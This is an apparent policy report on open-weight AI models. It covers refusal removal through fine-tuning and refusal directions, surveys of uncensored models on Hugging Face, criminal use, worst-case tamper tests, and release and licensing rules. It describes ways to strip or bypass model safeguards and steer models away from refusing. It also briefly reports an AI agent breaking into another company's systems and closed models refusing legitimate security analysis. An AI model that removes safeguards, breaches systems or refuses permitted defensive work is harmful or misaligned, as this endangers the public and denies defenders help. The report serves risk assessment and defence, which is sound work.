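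Filtering training data also seems to work poorly for controlling behaviour. Researchers found that removing toxic and generally harmful text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance can arise from almost any text. A model may also need examples of harmful behaviour to learn what to avoid.

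The evidence on refusal is mixed, though. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) cites a study in which models trained only to refuse were the most vulnerable to weight edits, while adding filtered data made them somewhat more robust. Filtering might help against one kind of tampering but not another.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for broad areas of science. They cite an ineffective attempt to use it on gpt-oss, and they see an open question in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

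### A challenge to the filtering results

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the main result of *Deep Ignorance*. They argue that a model's ignorance of a subject doesn't determine how quickly it can learn it. Suppose a model consists of one number, θ, which starts at zero, and the secret is some number y. The model contains no information about y. If one training step changes θ to

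θ + γ(y − θ)

then the model learns y immediately when γ = 1 but needs hundreds of steps to get close when γ = 0.01. It knew equally little at the start in both cases.

Real models can differ in the same way, because a model's weights can take different but equivalent forms that give the same answers at first but respond differently to training. Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* in a short 293-step test, then repeated it with the filtered model in an equivalent form.

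| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent form | 69.3% | 54.0% |

When rewritten in a form that learned more slowly, the unfiltered model scored only 42.7% on new questions. It therefore looked as resistant as the filtered model, even though nothing had been removed from its training data.

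Rosati and colleagues say that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the model was written. This claim goes further than their results, which they elsewhere limit to these runs and this amount of training. The filtered model caught up completely on the training questions. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0. The remaining gap may be real, but three runs per model are too few to be sure.

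Accuracy on new questions could also have risen without the model learning much biology, because training on multiple-choice questions could easily teach it test-taking shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology part of WMDP, so they used versions of the test that made such shortcuts harder. Rerunning the comparison for the full 10,000 steps, using questions without answer options, would show how much of the resistance remains.

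The challenge concerns how long filtered models can resist being taught dangerous knowledge. They still start with less of it, and removing their refusals doesn't supply it. But developers shouldn't count on that resistance lasting at least 10,000 training steps, because an attacker can choose the form of the training.

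## Modified models in circulation

Thousands of open-weight models with weakened or missing refusals are freely available online, and people have copied many of them so widely that they are hard to withdraw. Some criminals use them, but the available data don't measure the resulting harm. The data also contain almost no information about whether general compliance directions were used to make these models.

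### Three different counts

Most of these models circulate through Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), which the security company released in September 2026, is the most detailed survey. It covers repositories (pages that each hold the files of one model or dataset) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for terms associated with removed safeguards and went through everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates.

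| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of modified models | 8,164 |
| Merges of modified models with others | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| Unrelated search results | 5,367 |

Compression stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on a home computer. The first four types add up to 12,360 repositories linked to the removal of safeguards. Hugging Face held 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), so these repositories made up less than 0.5% of the total.

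Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, examined 17,104 models that their searches turned up and found that 11,598 lacked proper safeguards, using data from July 2025. They compare this number with the more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, most of which they did not examine. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models in July 2026, based on tags such as "uncensored".

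The counts differ partly because they use different units. Suppose someone removes a model's refusals and three other people publish compressed copies, but only two of the four repositories carry the tag. A researcher could correctly report one original model, four repositories or two tagged models. The lower figure for July 2026 therefore does not show a decline.

The two larger totals are close partly by coincidence. Lin and colleagues included sexual terms in their searches and counted any model without proper safeguards, even one that its developer had never trained to refuse. 10a Labs counted a model as an original only if someone had deliberately changed its safety behaviour. It also searched in Chinese and Japanese, and its data include a surge in new models after October 2025.

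The classification methods also differ. 10a Labs classified models with a single pass by GPT-5 and did not check the results against human judgements, so its error rate is unknown. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's description, parent models and training data, which helped them classify models with uninformative descriptions. Among models that people had already labelled, 98.85% of those the classifier flagged as uncensored were flagged correctly, while keyword matching classified 74% of models correctly. However, the labels came from developers' descriptions, and the safe examples came from official organisations. Models published by hobbyists are probably harder to classify.

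Lin and colleagues also sent 55 harmful requests to 12 of the models made by each of four methods, and to the models these were derived from. The table shows the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase.

| How the model was made | Parent models | Resulting models |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Removing a refusal direction | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
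| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Fine-tuning a model or removing its refusal direction greatly increased compliance, while compressing or merging models mostly left compliance close to that of the parent models. Even models that count as uncensored still refused roughly three requests in ten.

### How copying keeps models available

10a Labs argues that these models persist because people copy them. People have made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original. If Hugging Face removes an original, the copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other websites. The survey found at least 1,055 accounts that modify models and 1,011 that redistribute them. Only 24% of the accounts that modify models also redistribute them.

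The copies are very unevenly distributed. Other people have made about 1,800 copies of one uploader's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each, while the remaining originals average fewer than two. A model that nobody has copied would disappear from the site if its original were removed. 10a Labs doesn't report how many models have no copies.

Redistribution is also concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the compressed copies. Action against a few redistributors would therefore affect far more copies than action against the same number of producers. One of the three accounts disappeared after 10a Labs collected its data, along with 936 copies, or 11% of the total. 10a Labs writes that these models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Action against redistributors might not have a lasting effect, because much of the copying is automated and others could take it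 over.

Lin and colleagues searched five platforms other than Hugging Face and found 3,826 (33%) of their 11,598 models there. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that even after Hugging Face disabled five repositories containing hidden malware, a copy of one remained available on another site. Two of the five were advertised as uncensored, so people who look for such models may put their computers at risk.

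Removing copies of modified models wouldn't stop uploaders from publishing new originals. They published about 89 originals a month until a tool that automates the modification came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

### How Hugging Face enforces its rules

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed to do any of these things. The company therefore has to judge a model partly by what its uploader says it is for, which the uploader can easily change.

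In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up, as did similarly advertised models from other uploaders. One of these came with a claim that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one model.

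According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts on reports from users and does not look for such models itself. They found that 16.5% of the models carried a label warning that the content wasn't suitable for all audiences. They treat this figure as a measure of enforcement, but it is a poor measure of how often the company intervenes, because uploaders can add the label themselves and labelled models remain available.

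### Downloads and applications

Download counts greatly overstate the use of modified models. The models that Lin and colleagues found averaged 15,461 downloads, but fewer than 8% had more than 10,000. Ten models account for nearly half of all downloads, and at least seven of these are original releases by their developers. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is a base model released without safeguards.

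Even accurate download counts would not show how many people use a model, because one person can download it many times and one downloaded copy can serve thousands. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, because the public counts are less precise. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also counts the models that people derive from each release, as a second sign of demand. This second measure works less well here, because one of the three largest redistributors has copied more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of them uncensored.

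Software built on these models is better evidence of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were for document processing. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in new models, around the time another website made such models easier to install. 10a Labs infers that use depends more on convenience than on the number of models available. This is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it.

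The share of applications classified as malicious depends heavily on the definition. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 applications from GitHub, and the professionals classified only 14 (6%) as malicious. The researchers class 11 of these as "not safe for work" (NSFW) role-play, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, and three as NSFW storytelling. The professionals considered most of the other applications benign, a category that doesn't appear in 10a Labs' results. 10a Labs also counted as malicious any application with content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could cover a lot of legal material.

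Most of the 1,643 applications probably have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow, and these applications have about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each.

### Commercial hosting

Commercial services bring these models to people who couldn't run one themselves. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that use models without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered NSFW role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 70% charged for access, and 25 of the 52 used a model whose licence restricted commercial use.

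One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The researchers found only 183 accounts that mentioned paying, which they treat as a lower bound. They also cite reports that the service had hosted role-play prompts about child sexual abuse. The service bans such prompts and has begun to remove them, but some users have reworded theirs to get around the ban.

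Companies can also supply modified models. 10a Labs describes a company that paid a well-known uploader to make an uncensored model, which reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. The company sells access to this model alongside mainstream ones, and volunteers have published 73 copies on Hugging Face. Customers may not know how the model was changed, and action against the free copies would not affect the company's own copy.

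### Evidence of criminal use

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums for the names of the models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty advertised applications, and the others explained how to build one. Some sellers claimed their applications ran on an early base model that its developers had never trained to refuse. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not how many people bought the applications or committed crimes with them.

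The most recent official evidence is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post from 24 November in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. As Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the NCSC wrote that attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The attacks' effects ranged from outages to compromised systems.

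The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and wrote that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also said the tools give typical attackers no new capability. The attacks have instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

The quoted NCSC statement doesn't mention modified models or say how many attacks used open models instead of resold access. Attackers may not need modified models. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a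 weakness within 90 minutes. The NCSC's statement is good evidence that criminals use open models, but weak evidence of how much removing refusals contributes to attacks.

Removing safeguards may matter more as open models improve. Stokel-Walker reports Anthropic's September 2026 finding that a recent open-weight model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed.

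### Claimed benefits and objections

People also want these models for legitimate reasons. Security professionals look for vulnerabilities in the systems they defend, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of limited use to them. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) quotes the developer of one removal tool as saying that most demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agreed that unrestricted models can help defenders.

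The developers' own descriptions give little support to the claim about research. In Lin and colleagues' data, the descriptions of about 30% of the models mention NSFW role-play, which is often erotic, while those of fewer than 4% mention offensive cybersecurity and those of a similar share mention medical advice or anatomy. Sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot is usually legal, but it isn't research. Lin and colleagues list medical advice among "malicious functionalities", though a clinic might want a less restricted model for that purpose.

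Woodward objects mainly to offering modified models to everyone, because it spares determined criminals the effort of removing safeguards, which they could do themselves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argued that the benefits don't outweigh the risks and that nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose team identified the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Arditi reportedly favours a middle course in which people can customise models without removing nearly all the safeguards.

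### Changes that the surveys miss

The surveys give only a rough idea of how people modified these models. Lin and colleagues identified 548 models made by removing a refusal direction, which is 5% of their total, or about 19% excluding compressed copies. The share has probably risen since, because the automated tool released in November 2025 also removes a refusal direction and produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. But 21% of the originals in 10a Labs' survey have no information about the method.

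Neither survey has a category for models altered along a general compliance direction, such as one for helpfulness. A company that steers a model may also have no modified weights to publish. The surveys also miss most models whose refusals were weakened by accident. If the clinic's fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, and the clinic shared the model under an ordinary description, a search for "uncensored" would not find it.

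Researchers could look for this kind of damage by sending the same harmful requests to a random sample of ordinary fine-tuned models and to the models they came from. Lin and colleagues estimate that each model takes at least ten minutes to install. Installing 1,000 of them one after another would therefore take about a week, before any testing.

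## What release policies should assume

Before anyone outside can modify a model's weights, its developer has to decide whether to publish them, so a release policy depends largely on assumptions about what other people will do. The evidence supports four assumptions: someone will remove the model's refusals, some honest users will weaken them by accident, nobody can recall the weights, and tests of the unmodified model can understate the risk. There are reasonable objections to each that affect what a sensible policy would require.

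### Refusals after release

Hossain and colleagues got harmful answers from all 21 open-weight models they attacked, and at least one developer now plans for such attacks. The US company Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, its account of how it decided to release its Inkling models in 2026, that refusals can't be a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

Refusals can also be removed quickly. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (14 August 2026). Z.ai then published the weights. By 31 August, a start-up had released a version without the built-in refusals and was promoting it for offensive security work, according to Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026).

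Release policies should assume that people without the hardware to run the largest models could still use modified versions of them. Only one well-resourced actor has to modify a model, and a company can then sell access to the result. The best objection is that the largest models are hard to run, let alone change. GLM-5.3 has 753.3 billion parameters, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 753 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, accepts that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

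Harmless customisation can also weaken refusals, though it often doesn't. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found little damage when they fine-tuned models as a practitioner might, while Guo and colleagues sometimes found a lot. Because the effect is uncertain, anyone who changes a model has reason to test it again. Refusal training is still worthwhile for developers, since it limits what a visitor to a clinic's website can get from its chatbot.

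Developers should test separately for deliberate removal of a model's refusals and accidental damage to them. To plan for attackers, a developer should remove the refusals and measure what the model can do. That test doesn't measure accidental damage, so to help users such as a clinic, the developer should also customise the model in ordinary ways and measure how well the refusals survive.

### Why release is hard to reverse

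A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't recall them once they are published. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers also can't ensure that every copy receives safety updates. If someone discovers that a popular way of making a model more helpful also halves its resistance to jailbreaks, the developer can publish a repaired version, but a clinic running the original benefits only if it hears about the repair and installs it.

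A simple calculation shows why this matters for timing. Suppose a release has a 95% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 5% chance of doing harm worth 1,000. Its average value is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Now suppose the developer first restricts access for three months, at a cost of 10. If the model is dangerous, the developer finds out with probability d and keeps the weights private. The average value becomes

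0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 × (1 − d) − 10 = 35 + 50d

Delaying the release of an open-weight model is better only if there is more than a 0.2 probability (d) that the developer will learn something from the delay that would change the decision. There is less reason to delay releasing a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it once the harm appears.

Withdrawing a model can partly undo its release. Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it, even though existing copies remain. This probably matters more for very large models, which most people can use only through a hosting company, than for smaller ones. By 2 September 2026, people had downloaded the full GLM-5.3 94,403 times and a smaller version 441,348 times, according to noze. Withdrawal can therefore reduce casual use, but a policy shouldn't rely on it to stop anyone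 who already has a copy.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers used to estimate the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which tests only the model as published. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

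The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared them with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

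The biology results show that testing the released model can be very misleading. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the modified version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The modified version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and scored lower on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

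In cybersecurity, modification changed very little because the released model had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Neither the original nor the modified versions solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The two results fit the earlier distinction between willingness and capability. A test of the unmodified model understates the risk most when the model refuses to share what it knows. It may understate the risk very little when the model already answers freely or doesn't know enough to help.

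### How far to trust the result

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did, which would make their estimate of absolute risk too low. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't repeat the early stage of training, in which a model learns most of its knowledge.

Another limitation is that gpt-oss received extra training but the other open-weight models did not, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. This strengthens the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little risk beyond what existing models already posed.

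OpenAI also set the risk threshold, built the model and ran most of the tests, and it had an interest in releasing the model. The outside biology tests reduce this concern, but the study describes no equivalent for cybersecurity. A worst-case test estimates the worst that someone could do at the time, so the result may become outdated as attackers get better tools and training methods to combine with the published weights.

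The study doesn't help the clinic much either, because the researchers removed the refusals on purpose. Their results can't show how much gpt-oss would still refuse after being given a compliance vector or fine-tuned on harmless data. Testing compliance vectors as well would have added little to the worst case, since refusals had already fallen to nearly zero.

### Later tests

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by late 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released that year. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests on a tampered version of the model, and none of the ten families' documentation mentioned staged release. Some of the other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

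Thinking Machines describes a similar test of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that these versions offered no new help and were comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing.

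The company's post is weaker evidence than OpenAI provided. It gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the models came to causing concern. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, also found the accompanying model card much shorter than those US developers usually publish. By the company's description, its training only made the models willing to comply, while OpenAI also trained its model to be more capable in each dangerous subject.

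Governments have tested open-weight models too, but sometimes only after release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed its assessment on 8 July. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. The model was potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI warned that people who host a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. A jailbreak score is therefore useful to a clinic choosing a model for its website, but it measures very little of what an attacker could do with the weights.

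Researchers increasingly agree that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states. But nobody yet knows how to estimate that worst case rigorously. Hossain and colleagues' results show that the estimate depends heavily on the strength of the attack.

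### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by arguing that similar models were already available. This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a release adds compared with existing alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a broad consensus, formed by January 2025, that people should judge the risks of openness this way. That is sensible, because withholding a model protects hardly anybody if anyone can already download an equally capable one without refusals.

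But small increases in capability can add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous skill, serious harm becomes likely at 60, and a policy allows any release that beats the current best by no more than 5 points. Five releases in a row that each add 4 points would all be allowed, and the fifth would reach 60. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A policy could do this by setting a maximum score that doesn't change when another developer releases a stronger model.

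A developer that respects the ceiling while competitors ignore it loses users and may prevent little harm. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every developer. It is a less convincing reason for the developer with the most capable open-weight model to exceed the ceiling, because nobody can yet download an equivalent.

Open-weight models are also catching up. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

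Some evidence suggests that the remaining gap between open-weight and closed models still matters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US and UK evaluation in July of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, in 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so about 20 times on average. But such findings can become outdated quickly. A month later, according to Axios, Z.ai reported that only two of the models it had tested, both closed, outperformed GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, ExploitBench.

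The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, recommends a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because open-weight developers can't monitor use or block users. It sorts releases into three zones. A developer can fully release a green-zone model only if the risk is acceptable both for the original and for versions that others might modify to remove refusals. Yellow-zone models need restricted or staged release, and red-zone models stay unreleased. The framework also considers how well a society could withstand the harm, for example through its cyber defences.

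This handles removed refusals well, because the decision doesn't depend on refusals surviving. However, the framework recommends an overall judgement rather than a numerical threshold between zones, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai also has an interest in the outcome, since it releases open-weight models and its GLM-5.3 serves as an example of good practice.

### The case for openness

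Research is an especially strong reason to publish weights here, because almost everything known about refusal directions comes from models whose weights researchers could download. Thinking Machines makes the same point about the finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. If developers published no weights, these weaknesses could still exist, but fewer people could find them or test fixes.

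Openness also limits how much power a few companies hold. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review. Privacy may matter more to the clinic, which can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. It can also adapt the model to a local language or a medical specialism that a large developer has little reason to support.

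Open models also help defenders, sometimes because closed models refuse legitimate security work. *Media Monitor* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because questions about it triggered closed models' security filters.

Critics argue that these benefits don't justify every release. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open-weight ones, and Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models. Their positions are therefore weaker evidence than tests of the models themselves.

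The benefits also depend on which model a developer releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others, and argues against judging them all together. A clinic may need only a small model that poses little danger even without refusals. The hardest cases are the most capable models, which would be the most useful to attackers as well as to defenders and researchers.

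### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that could begin with access for a limited group, continue with monitored public access, and end with open weights. Defenders could use the early stages to repair weaknesses, and researchers could study the model's internal state. The company stresses that a model shouldn't move to the next stage automatically, but it hasn't yet specified what evidence would justify the move.

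Hosted fine-tuning is a useful intermediate stage. Customers can adapt the model, while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can withdraw access. The provider could also measure refusals before and after each customer's ordinary fine-tuning to learn how often they weaken by accident, which worst-case tests don't show. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to favour this stage, but the safety argument doesn't depend on that.

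Developers could also release part of the model and keep some layers on their own servers, so users couldn't run or alter the whole model on their own computers. Casper and colleagues note that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if those layers are a small part of the model, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down.

GLM-5.3 shows how brief the early stages can be. Z.ai announced restricted access by 14 August, and a modified version built on the weights was available by 31 August. Unless the security partners got access well before the announcement, they had at most 17 days to prepare. They may have fixed urgent problems by then, but 17 days is very little time for hospitals or small companies to update their software.

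### Rules for developers and modifiers

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the code of practice under the EU AI Act requires providers of openly licensed general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

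It isn't clear how this rule applies to refusal removal. Removing refusals usually leaves a model's capabilities about the same, so the case for treating the modifier as a provider would have to rest on systemic risk. That case seems reasonable for a very capable model, whose refusals might be the main obstacle to serious misuse. It would be hard to make for the clinic, because its steering vector might weaken refusals without changing the model's knowledge. Yet modifiers like the clinic most need a reminder to test their models again.

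In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers would check new models for safety before releasing them. According to Sun Media, the framework doesn't cover open models, and no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

Requiring pre-release checks only above a capability threshold would spare hobbyists and small laboratories a burden that makes little sense for weak models. Exempting all open-weight models would also spare them, but it is a poor fit for the most capable ones. If a check misses a danger in a closed model, the developer can still withdraw the model or add a filter, whereas with open weights the check may be the last chance to act.

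China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, puts more emphasis on the open-source community. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, its guidance says that model providers and open-source communities should agree on rules, list prohibited uses and tell users what responsibilities come with a downloaded model. Telling users could help the clinic if it includes a warning that customisation may weaken refusals. A list of prohibited uses probably won't deter someone who intends to break the law.

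### What licences can do

Many open-weight licences put few conditions on how people use a model. According to noze, GLM-5.3's licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word. It explicitly allows people to fine-tune the model and make their own versions, and adds one condition for businesses that sell access to the model. Willison notes that Inkling uses Apache 2.0, another standard permissive licence.

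Stricter licence terms might do little to stop people who deliberately remove refusals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that a model's original restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions. Nearly half of the web applications that Lin and colleagues identified used models whose licences restricted commercial use.

Licences are more likely to influence honest users. A developer could require anyone who offers a modified model to the public to repeat a short safety test and report the result. The clinic would probably comply. Developers should also avoid forbidding useful work. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety research. A ban on weakening refusals, for example, could stop researchers from running the worst-case tests that a good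 release policy needs.

### Publishing the directions themselves

Researchers who find a direction that weakens refusals have to decide how much to publish. One approach is to describe the work but withhold anything others could use immediately. Wallace and colleagues did this with their modified gpt-oss, describing the training only in general terms and keeping the resulting weights private. They argued that the value of disclosing the test outweighed the risk.

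The argument for publishing is that many directions are only differences between averages, which other people can easily recompute. Arditi and colleagues defended publishing their method on similar grounds, and newer results make secrecy look even less useful. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues computed refusal directions from seven safety datasets, most of which developers and researchers had published to help make models safer. They steered two models with 8 billion parameters away from refusal on harmful requests and towards it on harmless ones. They scored the steering by the average share of responses they could change in the two tests, so the maximum score is 1.

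| Model | Weakest dataset | Strongest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.96 |

These scores count a response as changed if any of the tested strengths worked, so a single strength might not score as well. Even so, withholding one vector wouldn't achieve much when several public datasets can produce a similar one.

Keeping a model's safety training data secret would offer little protection against steering and would make it harder for others to study how the model learned to refuse. Bodin and colleagues conclude that this data gives stronger vectors than other data, so publishing it might make a model easier to steer. But the difference was inconsistent. One outside dataset scored 0.98 on Tülu 3, higher than two of the three datasets from the model's own training.

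The two positions are easier to reconcile if the decision to release depends on how hard the work is to reproduce. A modified model that cost a million dollars to train would save an attacker a great deal, so there is good reason to withhold it. A direction computed as a simple average would save very little. Vectors that researchers optimise to overcome refusal fall somewhere in between, and readers can usually understand the result without the vectors' numerical values.

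The larger danger with compliance vectors meant for ordinary use is that someone publishes them without a warning. A clinic might download a vector described as reducing over-refusal and assume that its author had tested it. Anyone who shares such a vector should report its effect on plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and name the model and the strengths tested. Publishing these tests helps defenders much more than attackers. Goyal and Daumé III published the code and data from their study, which makes similar checks easier to run.

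### What each party could check

Before release, a developer could make a version of the model that doesn't refuse and measure its dangerous capabilities with the tools an attacker would have. It should compare the results with existing open-weight models and with a fixed limit. If possible, it should modify the comparison models in the same way, which OpenAI did not do. Publishing the scores would let others judge the release decision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, the training method or the model's tools change substantially.

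The developer could separately test the effects of ordinary customisation by fine-tuning the model on a few harmless tasks, steering it towards helpfulness and a fixed format, and measuring refusals after each change. If refusals weaken easily, the developer should say so in the release notes. It could also publish a small set of safety examples for customers to mix into their own training data, since Guo and colleagues found that as few as ten could repair the damage from harmless fine-tuning.

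A deployer like the clinic should test the model before and after each change, with the same requests and the same judge. The tests should include jailbreaks and requests that press the model to comply, because Goyal and Daumé III found that plain harmful requests aren't enough. Some prompts should use the clinic's normal format rules, and some should cover subjects close to any on which it has made the model more willing to answer. The clinic should also include harmless questions to check whether a repair has brought back over-refusal.

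The number of requests matters. Suppose the clinic sends 100 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of this result would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The clinic can therefore be fairly confident that the rate of harmful answers is below about 3% for requests of that kind, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. With 1,000 requests and no harmful answers, that upper limit would be about 0.3%. Staff should also read a sample of the answers to catch the judge's mistakes.

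A hosting platform can check models that neither the original developer nor the clinic will see. It could start with the most downloaded modified models and compare each with its original, as described in the previous section. It could then show the result on the model's page, which would inform users without requiring the platform to guess the uploader's intentions.

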